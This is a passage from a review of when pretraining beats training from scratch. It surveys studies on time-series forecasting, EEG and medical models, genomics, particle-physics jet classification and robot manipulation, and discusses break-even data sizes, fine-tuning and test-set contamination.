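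The 200-point limit matters even more for the datasets where pretrained models kept their lead. Every training set ends at the same date, so on a long series the latest 200 points are the same whether the models get 2% or 100% of the training data. This is true of 13 of the 30 datasets. On those, only XGBoost could improve with more data, because ARIMA and ETS were fitted to the same 200 points each time and Naive has nothing to learn. On Pedestrian, 200 hours is little more than a week, which is hardly enough to learn how weekends differ from weekdays.

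XGBoost was not a strong stand-in for specialists in general, because Jerome and Simon did not tune it and trained it on raw values. Trees handle raw values badly when a series has a trend. If sales have never exceeded 100, for example, a tree has no examples from which to predict 120.

They also left out neural networks trained from scratch. The *Chronos* results suggest that including such networks would probably erase the lead on Electricity but not the one on Pedestrian. On hourly electricity, PatchTST, a transformer trained on that dataset alone, had a MASE of 1.349. The best of five Chronos models had 1.348, and the other four did worse than PatchTST. On pedestrian counts, the largest Chronos model had an error of 0.187, compared with 0.229 for the best specialist network, by a measure that scores the whole range of predicted outcomes.

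The design also favours the pretrained models at small training sizes because every model could read the history before the test window at forecast time, whatever share of the data the classical methods had trained on. With 2% of the Pedestrian data, XGBoost trained on 267 hours, while Chronos-Bolt could read the latest 2,048. The classical methods also started their forecasts from this longer history, so the comparison is reasonable for someone who has years of records and is deciding how much of them to train on. It is much less useful for a shop that opened last month and has no such history to give either kind of model.

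For each dataset, Jerome and Simon also picked the best of six pretrained models and the best of four classical methods after seeing the test scores. A user who must choose one pretrained model in advance would usually reach the break-even point sooner.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could in principle let the pretrained models benefit from task data too. Jerome and Simon mainly used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

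W + B × A

where B and A are thin matrices. With the setting they chose, a layer with a million weights (1,000 by 1,000) needs only 16,000 trainable numbers.

LoRA rarely helped. With the full training data, the median improvement over zero-shot use was 0.6%. The error fell by more than 5% on 3 datasets and rose by more than 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series, including a 52% increase on a weekly series with 227 training points. Updating all the weights beat zero-shot use on only 9 datasets.

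In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) found instead that fine-tuning consistently improved the accuracy of two newer models, Chronos-2 and TTM. They trained for up to 4,000 steps with many examples in each, while Jerome and Simon trained for at most 300 steps with one example in each and used a LoRA learning rate 50 times higher. Jerome and Simon had also reduced each collection of series to one, often by averaging, which left far less to learn from. Their result is a good reason not to fine-tune casually on one short series, but it isn't a reason to avoid fine-tuning altogether.

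### Datasets the models had already seen

A zero-shot score means little if the model trained on the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, checked which of 401 datasets had been used to train or test 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of them.

The datasets in the break-even study also overlap considerably with pretraining data. According to the list in *Chronos*, the original Chronos models trained on 8 of the 30, including Electricity and Pedestrian, and on 2 more at other time resolutions, including Wind-Farms. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024), which introduced Moirai, lists 20 of the 30.

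The Chronos developers held out only the last 24 hours of Electricity for testing. Jerome and Simon drew their test windows from about the last 5,260 hours, so the model had already seen nearly all of that data. The Pedestrian overlap is less exact because they averaged many sensors into one series, but the average keeps the shared daily and weekly rhythms. Both findings of overlap depend on Chronos-Bolt having trained on the same data as Chronos. Amazon's *Chronos-Bolt (Base)* does not list the training sets and states only that the model was not exposed to the 27 datasets that Chronos also held out.

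Even a small overlap between training and test data may matter. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a published Moirai model, whose training data included 0.1% of the test data, with a version trained on a corpus without any overlap. The published model's percentage error was 4 points lower at the smallest model size and 34 points lower at the largest. The two corpora also differed in other ways, so leakage may not account for the whole difference.

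Information can also leak through related series. In another experiment, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer to forecast the S&P 500 share index during the crash of early 2020, leaving that index out of the training data. When the training data included other countries' share indices from 2020, the model's average error up to the start of May was about 12% lower than when those series stopped in 2019. They argue that hourly data can likewise leak information about a minute-by-minute version of the same series, which would make Wind-Farms a contaminated test for Chronos-Bolt.

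Overlap cannot explain all 16 lasting leads, however. According to the published lists, the winning model had not trained on the dataset in 9 of the 16 cases. The most convincing of these is Australian electricity demand, which Chronos held out of training. Chronos-Bolt scored 0.337 on it, while XGBoost scored 0.740 even with 138,441 training points. Overlap did not guarantee a win either. ARIMA beat Moirai on Wind-Farms, although Moirai had trained on the entire dataset.

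### Tests on newly collected series

New data avoids most of this problem. For *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) recorded one home's daily electricity use over two years. They fine-tuned TimesFM, a pretrained model with about 500 million parameters, and trained a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters from scratch. When forecasting 128 days ahead, the small network had an average error of 4.28, and TimesFM had an average error of 4.49.

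Karaouli and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters depend heavily on how closely the new series resembles their training data. Part of their evidence is that the models did well on regular artificial waves and worse on irregular ones. But the irregular waves were also harder to forecast, because the models' input did not cover their full cycles. On the household data, another pretrained model, TiRex, had an error of 3.78 in the zero-shot test with the same history and forecast lengths. If the test days were also the same, TiRex beat the small network without any training on the home's data, and the household result is evidence against TimesFM more than against pretraining.

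More recent models have done well on unfamiliar data. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, September 2026) tested six of them, including Chronos-2 and TiRex, on three series, two of which were outside the models' known training data. On Poland's hourly electricity load from 2024 and 2025, the best models had errors of about 3.9% when forecasting 12 hours ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA. On second-by-second traffic counts from a Romanian junction, the best models had errors of 17% at the shortest forecast length, compared with 22% for ARIMA.

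The third series, the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, behaves much more like a random walk. One day ahead, TiRex had an error of 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for a method that only adds the average past drift to the latest price. At 252 trading days, about a year, TiRex had the lower error, 8.3% compared with 9.7%. The fund's price history is public, so the training data of some of the models may include it.

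Michael and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data, so their results contain no break-even points. Their baselines were also weak. They fixed ARIMA's structure in advance and trained a deliberately small PatchTST on a short stretch of data before each forecast. They also left out the obvious baseline for hourly electricity, a forecast that copies the same hour from the day or week before. In Jerome and Simon's study, copying the last cycle was the best classical method on the Electricity dataset.

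## Brain recordings and other scientific measurements

Brain recordings are also time series, but unlike in most of the cases so far, more training data can increase the advantage of pretrained models. In September 2026, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* reported that this advantage grew with the number of labelled recordings.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software can use the signals to identify stages of sleep, detect seizures, or tell whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand, which could let a paralysed person control a cursor. Labelled recordings are scarce, and the signals vary between people and electrode layouts. A benchmark called EEG-Arena covers 30 pretrained models, 25 specialist models and 57 tasks from 23 datasets.

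### An edge that grew with more labels

The researchers fine-tuned ten of the pretrained models and trained a second copy of each from scratch, using 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of each task's training labels. On two-class tasks they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 50%. On the other tasks they used F1, averaged over the classes.

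The average edge was 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 points with all of them. The paper plots results for the four amounts in between without giving the numbers, but it reports that all ten models had a positive edge with at least 25% of the labels. The researchers suggest that pretraining teaches general features of brain signals, which a model can only connect to a particular task once it has enough labels.

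A simpler possibility is that neither copy learned anything from the smallest budgets. The appendix supports this for EEGMat, where the model must distinguish mental arithmetic from rest. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the pretrained architectures, HEAR-Large and CodeBrain, and for ShallowConvNet, a small network designed for EEG in 2017.

| Share of labels | HEAR-Large, pretrained | HEAR-Large, from scratch | CodeBrain, pretrained | CodeBrain, from scratch | ShallowConvNet |
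|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5% and 10% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 70.4 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 82.0 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 63.4 |
| 100% | 79.6 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 68.8 |

With 10% of the labels, eight of the ten pretrained copies and eight of the ten from-scratch copies scored exactly 50%. The advantage of pretraining, measured this way, has to start near zero because even a pretrained model needs some labels to learn what the answers mean. With more labels, the advantage would presumably rise to a peak and then fall or level off, and EEG-Arena may cover only the rising part.

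The figures for small budgets are also less reliable than they look. The paper states that the test sets stayed the same at every budget, but the appendix implies that they shrank along with the training sets on at least two tasks. A model that always gives the same answer would get the same F1 every time on a fixed test set, but the published F1 for such models changes with the budget. On TUSL, a task about abnormal slow waves, the scores with 2% of the labels fit a test set of five clips, compared with 255 at the full budget. One pretrained model scored 93% on TUSL with 5% of the labels, 62% with 25% and 77% with all of them. Averaging over many tasks removes some of this noise, but the 0.4-point edge is still much weaker evidence than the 8.2-point edge.

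The larger figure is partly due to weak from-scratch copies. With all the EEGMat labels, ShallowConvNet beat the from-scratch copy of HEAR-Large by 15 points, so that copy understated what a model can learn from the labels alone. Pretrained HEAR-Large's lead over ShallowConvNet rose and then fell as labels were added, and was 20 points with 25% of the labels and 11 points with all of them. One task isn't enough to show how common this pattern is.

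Another possibility is that the full datasets are still too small for the pretrained models' advantage to start shrinking. The experiment can't test this because it doesn't go beyond them. EEGMat's full test set has only about 820 four-second clips, and its training set is probably no more than a few times larger.

A test with the pretrained weights frozen and only the output layer trained gives some support to the researchers' explanation. With all the EEGMat labels, frozen HEAR-Large stayed at 50% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% after full fine-tuning, so its pretrained features seem to need adjusting before they are useful. But about three quarters of the clips show rest, so a model with only weak evidence would do best by predicting "rest" every time. Its balanced accuracy would then be 50%, whatever it had learned.

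### Specialist networks, model size and pretraining data

The pretrained models also outranked the specialists on most tasks, so weak from-scratch copies can't be the whole explanation. The gap varied widely. On OpenBMI, where the task is to tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or right hand, the pretrained REVE-base reached a balanced accuracy of 85.3% on people it had not been trained on, compared with 76.0% for the best specialist. On a dataset with five sleep stages, the specialist U-Sleep scored 75.1%, slightly ahead of the best pretrained model at 74.2%.

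The number of labels may be part of the reason. An eight-hour night gives 960 labelled 30-second stretches, while an imagined-movement experiment needs a separate trial for every label. Specialist models could therefore already have enough sleep data to catch up. However, the sleep recordings also have only two channels, which several of the pretrained models can't use.

Some of the other tests are weak evidence for either side. On one migraine task, REVE-base classified every clip correctly when the training and test clips came from the same people, and every clip incorrectly when they came from different people. All of a person's clips have the same correct answer, so in the first case a model can succeed by recognising the person. Another model scored 100% on the second test set by always giving the same answer, so that set evidently contained only people with migraine or only people without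 it.

Larger pretrained models were not consistently better. REVE-large, with 408 million parameters, scored 12 points lower on OpenBMI than REVE-base, with 69 million. The models also differ in their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The evidence on pretraining data is stronger, because the researchers held the architecture fixed. They pretrained REVE-base six times, on 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings. Across this range, average performance after fine-tuning rose by 6.7 points when the test recordings came from people in the training set and by 4.2 points when they came from new people. After longer pretraining, fine-tuning changed the weights less but the model's output representations more. The researchers saw no sign of the harm that very long pretraining did to some language models.

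### Heart monitors and brain scans

Recordings from heart monitors mostly follow the familiar pattern. Kite, Siam and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Telemetry Potential*, pretrained networks on about 147,000 hours of signals from hospital patients. The networks learned to represent one-minute recordings similarly if they came from the same patient and differently if they didn't. Kite and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to estimate a patient's age, sex and four heartbeat measurements, including heart rate, using 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels.

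Pretraining helped at nearly every model size even with all the labels, and the benefit generally grew as labels became scarcer. With 10% or 1% of the labels, pretraining lowered the loss by as much as 20% to 40%. For the heartbeat measurements, however, the benefit was larger at 10% than at 1%.

Kite and colleagues suggest that the pretraining task caused this. A patient's heart rate changes from hour to hour, so a network that learns to recognise patients also learns to ignore heart rate, and it needs some labels to reverse this. A similar mismatch might contribute to the EEG result. Percentages can also mislead, because the heartbeat dataset has only about 90,000 labelled recordings. One percent of its training portion is roughly 800, whereas age and sex labels were available for millions of recordings. The exception may therefore have arisen because, again, there were too few labels for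 either copy to learn much.

But pretraining can help with far fewer labels than that. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of FOMO25, a competition in which teams pretrained models on brain scans. The teams then fine-tuned them on 21 cases to detect infarcts (tissue killed by a lack of blood), 23 to outline tumours called meningiomas, and 200 to estimate age. The fine-tuning scans came from India and Boston, and the test scans from Danish hospitals.

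The table compares two baselines that had no pretraining with the best result among teams limited to the organisers' pretraining data. One baseline used the same labels as the teams, and the other used 25 to 200 labelled Danish cases, depending on the task. Dice measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best pretrained model | Same labels, no pretraining | Danish labels, no pretraining |
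|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts (AUC, higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Tumour outlines (Dice, higher is better) | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Age (average error in years) | 10.96 | 16.79 | 13.05 |

Overall, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above the baseline that used the same labels, but only two ranked above the baseline that used Danish labels. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because it shows the best of ten models on each task, chosen after the test. A different team won each task, and the winner on infarcts had a Dice score of 0.003 on tumours.

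Pretraining therefore partly made up for both a shortage of labels and a change of hospital. These benefits can't be separated because every team in the competition faced both problems at once. Munk and colleagues caution that the results are not evidence about tasks with abundant labels. They add that supervised training remains competitive when large labelled datasets exist, citing an age model from the competition's unrestricted track with an error of only 6.8 years.

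### Specialists that matched pretrained models

In some other fields, models trained only on a task's own data already do about as well as pretrained models. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on more than 50 tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting.

For genomics and satellite images, Xu and colleagues automated the design of specialist models. Their program starts with a standard convolutional network, which passes small filters over the input. For each layer, the program searches for the best filter width and spacing between the positions the filter reads. It then tunes the training settings and trains the chosen network. For forecasting, they used autoregression, which is ARIMA without the terms for past forecast errors.

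| Field | Measure | Best pretrained model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, 18 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 78.80 | 77.85 |
| Forecasting, 28 tasks | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

The genomics specialists had at most 10.5 million parameters, while some of the pretrained models had 2.5 billion. Much of the specialists' lead came from tasks about histone modifications, which are chemical changes to the proteins that DNA winds around. The forecasting specialist had at most 513 parameters.

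The forecasting result also shows how much a careless baseline can exaggerate the value of pretraining. Standard automated ARIMA software, which typically uses only about the last five values, had an average error of 0.896 on these tasks. Autoregression that could use up to 512 past values had an average error of 0.551, close to that of the best pretrained model. Break-even points for time series may be just as sensitive to such settings.

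Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% of the task data. In genomics, two of the three leading pretrained models beat the specialist, although none had with all the data. Those two models therefore lose their advantage somewhere between 20% and 100% of the labels, the reverse of the EEG pattern. In satellite imaging and forecasting, only one pretrained model beat the specialist with 20% of the data.

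These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Xu and colleagues did not train the pretrained models' architectures from random weights. The specialists also had an advantage because the program could choose a new design for every task. EEG-Arena used published specialist designs instead, so a similar search might narrow the lead of its pretrained models. However, the pretrained models in the 2024 comparison are now old, and it did not include newer forecasters such as Chronos-2 and TiRex, which have done well on unfamiliar series.

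### Changing what the pretraining data contains

Particle physics offers a cleaner way to study pretraining data, because simulators can produce nearly any mixture researchers want. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) used two existing datasets of simulated jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. A single quark or gluon usually produces a jet with one core, while a heavy particle that decays into several quarks can produce a jet with two, three or four.

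The task was to sort jets into ten classes by the particle that started them. Most of these classes involve jets with several cores. Uslu and colleagues pretrained transformers with about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters on different mixtures of about 25.6 million jets each. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 77 million labelled jets, without repeating any.

Pretraining on single-core jets alone lowered the loss. Adding jets with several cores lowered it further at every model size, and the largest models benefited most. Pretraining therefore still helped with tens of millions of labels, although these models are very small by current standards.

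The mixture also changed the best way to spend additional compute. For a given amount of compute C, Uslu and colleagues estimated the model size N and number of training jets D that gave the lowest loss. The best values followed

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

where a and b add up to about 1.

| Pretraining data | a (model size) | b (task data) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| One core only | 0.526 | 0.474 |
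| One and two cores | 0.265 | 0.735 |
| One, three and four cores | 0.283 | 0.717 |
| All kinds | 0.224 | 0.776 |

With 100 times more compute, a team training from scratch should make its model about 11 times larger and use about 9 times more jets. If the team first pretrains the model on all kinds of jets, it should make the model only about 3 times larger and use about 36 times more jets. Uslu and colleagues suggest that good pretrained features replace some parameters, so a smaller model can reach the same loss.

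This gives another reason why a pretrained model might use additional labels better, as in EEG-Arena. It also shows that the amount of pretraining data is a poor guide by itself, since all the mixtures contained the same number of jets. The experiment does not show whether variety or domain match matters more, because the mixtures with several cores were both more varied and closer to the final task. Separating the two would require a mixture that is varied but unlike the task.

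## Robot manipulation, where task data is scarce

Robotics researchers usually have to collect task data by hand, whereas particle physicists can simulate millions of labelled jets. In the standard method, learning from demonstrations, a person steers a robot arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. A model called a policy then learns to predict the next movements from the images, and the arm carries them out.

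Recording a robot demonstration takes at least as long as performing the task. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh et al., 2026) describes a collection of 134,806 demonstrations lasting 3,553 hours, an average of about 95 seconds each. At that rate, one person would need most of a working year to record 67,000 demonstrations, the number of reviews in the smallest Yelp training set.

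### Blind trials at Toyota

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested whether demonstrations of other tasks can reduce this work. At the Toyota Research Institute, they pretrained a large behaviour model, a policy that learns many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They recorded 545 of those hours themselves, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public collections. The model takes camera images, the arms' positions and a written instruction as input and predicts the next 1.6 seconds of movement. The robot carries out half of that movement before the model predicts again.

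They fine-tuned copies of this model on single tasks and compared them with policies of the same architecture, each trained on one task alone. On real robots, the single-task policies trained for 100,000 steps and the fine-tuned ones for 30,000, so the comparison probably avoids the early stopping that misled researchers on object detection. The single-task policies were trained "from scratch" only in a looser sense, because both kinds of policy started with an image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures, so the experiment measures what robot pretraining adds to image pretraining.

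The tests consisted of 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy attempted each real task 50 times under each condition. The person running the test did not know which policy was in control, the policies alternated in random order, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped the tester put the objects back in the same places. This care matters because, with 50 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, or 10 points for the difference between two policies. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

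The table shows success rates on real robots for two short tasks whose demonstrations were also part of the pretraining data.

| Task | Demonstrations | From scratch | Pretrained only | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug right side up | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |

Pretraining gave an advantage of 38 points with 49 demonstrations and 4 points with 490. This fits the usual pattern of the advantage shrinking as training data grows, but the two results come from different tasks, and the mug policies had little room to improve.

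Pretraining also helped with five longer tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as slicing an apple. Each task had 229 to 533 demonstrations. The fine-tuned policies succeeded significantly more often on two of the tasks and completed significantly more of the steps on four. The from-scratch policy never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, even with all 229 demonstrations. A policy fine-tuned on 15% of them, or about 34, did significantly better.

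Barreiros and colleagues varied the amount of task data more systematically, training on 15%, 50% and 100% of the 392 demonstrations for each of five simulated kitchen tasks. The fine-tuned policies completed more of the steps than those trained from scratch at every size, but their success rate was significantly higher only at 50% and 100%. Full successes were rare on these tasks, which makes differences hard to detect with little data, as in the EEG experiments. The researchers found by interpolation that fine-tuning needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match training from scratch. Overall, they estimate that pretraining reduces the demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five.

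### Unfamiliar conditions and no fine-tuning

In simulation, pretraining helped more when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better on 3 under familiar conditions and on 10 when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. Tests on real robots did not show the same increase. There, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better in 2 of 3 tests under familiar conditions and in 2 of 5 with new objects or a different robot station.

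Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation but worse on real robots under familiar conditions. It often carried out the wrong task, which Barreiros and colleagues attribute partly to its small language component. After the tests, they found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. In a smaller rerun in simulation, fixing the error made little difference under familiar conditions but helped when conditions changed.

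### Adding language, video and other robots

Robot pretraining can include more than demonstrations from the robot that will do the task. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 policies to find out which other data helps. They used about 4,000 hours of robot and human activity and 50 million image-text examples. All the policies started from a pretrained vision-language model. They then trained the baseline only on demonstrations from the target robot, about 520 hours in total.

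Four additions to the training data helped policies handle changed conditions and new tasks, and follow instructions more accurately: general questions and answers about images, written descriptions of the robot's movements, written descriptions of videos of people, and demonstrations from other robots. Combining all four gave a success rate of 72.6% on new simulated tasks. But none of them significantly changed performance on familiar tasks under familiar conditions, so testing only those tasks would not have shown the benefit.

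The form of the video data mattered too. Lin and colleagues converted videos into short codes that stood for movements. These codes helped only when robot data was scarce, and the gain faded as the team added more of it. Written descriptions of similar videos helped even with the full robot dataset.

### Video pretraining for car manufacturing

In *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*, Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) at Mimic Robotics and BMW used video more directly. They built a policy, FLUX-mimic, from a video model pretrained on millions of hours of footage. They compared it with π0.5, which was pretrained on web data and demonstrations from many robots, and with a single-task policy whose only pretrained part was an image encoder.

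In one task, a robot with human-like hands picked foam car parts from a bin and placed them in slots. Chisari and colleagues trained each policy on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of demonstrations and tested it 40 times at each size. The table shows success rates with 1 hour and 32 hours of data.

| Policy | 1 hour | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 7.5% | 70.0% |
| π0.5 | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| FLUX-mimic | 45.0% | 92.5% |

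FLUX-mimic reached 77.5% with two hours of demonstrations and 95.0% with eight, so two hours was enough for it to at least match the single-task policy trained on 32. However, its video pretraining included all the recordings of this task, so even the one-hour version had been trained on video from the other 31 hours, though not on the recorded arm movements. A factory starting on a new task would not have that video and might need more demonstrations.

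The lead also depended on how the model was pretrained. Across four tasks with the human-like hands, FLUX-mimic averaged 82.8%, the single-task policies 52.6% and π0.5 27.6%. Chisari and colleagues note that π0.5 learned mostly from robots with two-finger grippers. On a gripper robot, π0.5 and FLUX-mimic tied at 60%. Domain match therefore seems to include the robot's body as well as the objects and the task.

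### A possible break-even point

Single-task policies can thus beat a pretrained policy that suits the robot poorly, but this does not show how much task data they need to catch up. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) comes closest to measuring that amount. It compares a fine-tuned π0.5 with ACT, which had no robot pretraining but started with a pretrained image encoder. A robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars had to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The table shows successes in 40 attempts.

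| Demonstrations | ACT | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 |

ACT overtakes π0.5 between 50 and 100 demonstrations. Its lead is not statistically significant at 100 or 200 demonstrations alone. But when the two sets of results are pooled, ACT succeeds in 72 of 80 attempts and π0.5 in 59 of 80, a gap that would rarely arise by chance if the attempts were independent.

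Another concern is that the training recipe probably held π0.5 back. It trained for 6,000 steps, whereas published recipes typically use 20,000 or more. With 200 demonstrations, it was trained on each recorded frame about twice, compared with eight times for ACT. Cowling also froze the part of π0.5 that processes images and language. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) reports that doing the same on simulated tasks cut π0.5's success rate from 98% to 47% on long tasks and by 23 points on a set of short ones. Cowling also tested π0.5 in dimmer light than ACT, and the person scoring the attempts knew which policy was running. The crossing is real for these two recipes, but a better-tuned π0.5 might have stayed ahead.

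More demanding tasks show no sign of a break-even point. Allshire and colleagues trained policies for four delicate tasks, including pulling a credit card from a wallet and putting the cap on a pen. On all four, policies pretrained on 3,500 hours of data did better than those trained from scratch, and policies pretrained on 7,000 hours did better still. Longer training on the task may not close such gaps. *AIRoA-0* (2026) used the same demonstrations to fine-tune models with different amounts of pretraining, and the gap between them stopped narrowing after the first thousand updates. That gap was in the error of their predicted movements, not in their success at the task.

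### What enough demonstrations would cost

The recording time for a task is easy to estimate:

hours = demonstrations × seconds per demonstration ÷ 3,600

Cowling's demonstrations lasted 17 seconds on average, so 100 take about 28 minutes, or roughly an hour if each scene reset takes 20 seconds. If the break-even point for a simple task is that low, almost anyone with a robot can reach it.

Longer tasks require much more recording time. If a from-scratch policy needs three to five times as many demonstrations, it would take roughly 700 to 1,150 to match the breakfast-table policy fine-tuned on 229. At 95 seconds each, recording them would take 18 to 30 hours. This would still not reach the break-even point, because the fine-tuned policy could also learn from the additional demonstrations.

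Nobody knows where the break-even point for such a task lies, or whether it has one. If it were at 10,000 demonstrations, recording them would take about 264 hours, or six to seven working weeks, not counting resets and failed attempts. The Toyota collection contains about one hour per task. Recording that many demonstrations for each of its 532 tasks would take about 140,000 hours, or 70 years of full-time work.

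Task data is a bigger obstacle than the robot. Allshire and colleagues' two-armed station cost $8,000, but they call collecting more demonstrations for every delicate task prohibitively expensive. Chisari and colleagues describe task data as the main cost of using learned policies in factories.

Researchers can make better use of human time by starting from a policy that already partly works. To teach a robot to fold boxes, Allshire and colleagues first fine-tuned on 10 hours of carefully standardised demonstrations, but performance reached only 24%. They then let the policy run and had a person take over whenever it struggled. Each round produced only 1 to 1.5 hours of data, but they found that these corrections were crucial for good performance.

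Reinforcement learning can also reduce the need for demonstrations. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained policies succeeded in all 30 attempts on every task tested after an average of 19 minutes of practice on the robot. The method outperformed earlier ones that applied reinforcement learning from scratch. Both approaches favour pretraining because, as with competition mathematics, a model with random weights would have few successes to build on.

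### Plentiful data in simulation

In a simulator, a program can produce demonstrations without a person. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses 100,000 successful attempts by a simulated robot, trained by reinforcement learning, as pretraining data. Recording that many by hand at 95 seconds each would take about 2,600 hours. The same method could also supply task data wherever a realistic simulation of the task exists.

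Training from scratch already competes with fine-tuning on some simulated tasks, even when people record the demonstrations. Under familiar conditions, Barreiros and colleagues' from-scratch policies were statistically indistinguishable from the fine-tuned ones on 12 of the 16 simulated tasks and significantly better on one. Most of these tasks had only 196 demonstrations. On turning a cup upside down, which had 490, the from-scratch policy succeeded 68.5% of the time and the fine-tuned one 33.5%, mainly because the fine-tuned policy often never started moving.

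More data also brings pretrained models closer together. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned six of them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. On one set of ten tasks, five of the six models succeeded 31% to 94% of the time with 50 demonstrations in total, and 97% to 99% with all 432. A policy trained from scratch might reach the same success rates, but they did not train one. *Sparse2Act* (2026) included a from-scratch model, which still performed poorly after 1,000 training steps. The experience with object detectors suggests that the run may have been too short to show what the model could learn.

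Success rates in simulation do not always match those on real robots. On the kiwi task, the policy fine-tuned for real robots succeeded 82% of the time, while the one fine-tuned for simulation succeeded 9%, partly because the simulator imposed a shorter time limit. Averages over several tasks are more reliable. Across 12 versions of their policies, Allshire and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between success rates in simulation and on real robots.

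## Why the edge fades in some cases and lasts in others

The nine cases differ in too many ways for one cause to explain them all. The table lists the cause that best fits each result.

| Case | Comparison | Task data | What happened to the edge | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ratings | Pretrained transformer and smaller LSTM from scratch | 67,000 to 16.7 million reviews | Shrank to between 1 and 3 points | Accuracy near its ceiling |
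| Object detection | Same detector, pretrained and random weights | 1,000 to 118,000 images | Vanished or reversed with ImageNet labels, lasted with masked pretraining | What the pretraining task taught |
| Translation | Same model with and without pretraining, then rankings of unlike systems | 1,200 to 41 million sentence pairs | Nearly vanished in older models, but pretrained models now lead | Far larger pretraining |
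| Python code | Same architecture | Up to 22 billion characters, later 500 billion tokens | Faded in early models, grew in a later one | Longer pretraining that included code |
| Competition problems | Same architecture | About 100 billion tokens | Lasted, at 9 to 21 points | Better starting weights |
| Tables | Pretrained transformer and specialists | Up to 1 million rows | Shrank, and reversed on some large tables | Enough rows to reveal the pattern |
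| Time series | Zero-shot models and classical methods | Dozens to hundreds of thousands of points | Lasted on 16 of 30 datasets | Patterns too complex for simple rivals |
| Brain recordings | Same architecture | 2% to 100% of the labels | Grew from 0.4 to 8.2 points | Too few labels at the low end |
| Robots | Mostly the same architecture | 12 to 533 demonstrations, or up to 32 hours | Lasted on hard tasks, may have reversed on an easy one | Scarce task data |

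For reviews, tables and time series, the rival also had a different design, so these results are weaker evidence about pretraining itself.

### Task data and the difficulty of the task

The number of training examples matters relative to how many the task requires. With about 100 demonstrations, a robot policy without robot pretraining overtook a pretrained one at putting a ball in a basket, but an LSTM trained on 16.7 million reviews did not match RoBERTa. The best test of this factor is in object detection, where He and colleagues varied the number of photographs while keeping the detector fixed.

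The value of extra pretraining also depends on the amount of task data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros and colleagues pretrained robot policies on a quarter, half, or all of their own tasks, or on all of them plus public data. They then fine-tuned each policy on five simulated kitchen tasks. With 15% of the fine-tuning demonstrations, every increase in pretraining data brought a significant improvement. They report a significant benefit from the public data with up to half of the demonstrations, but not with all of them.

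Brain recordings resist this explanation, since the edge grew with more labels, although larger datasets might still show it shrinking.

### Domain match

Isik and colleagues isolated the effect of domain match well in translation by changing the pretraining language while keeping the model fixed. When the pretraining language was a poor match for the translation task, more pretraining sometimes made translations worse.

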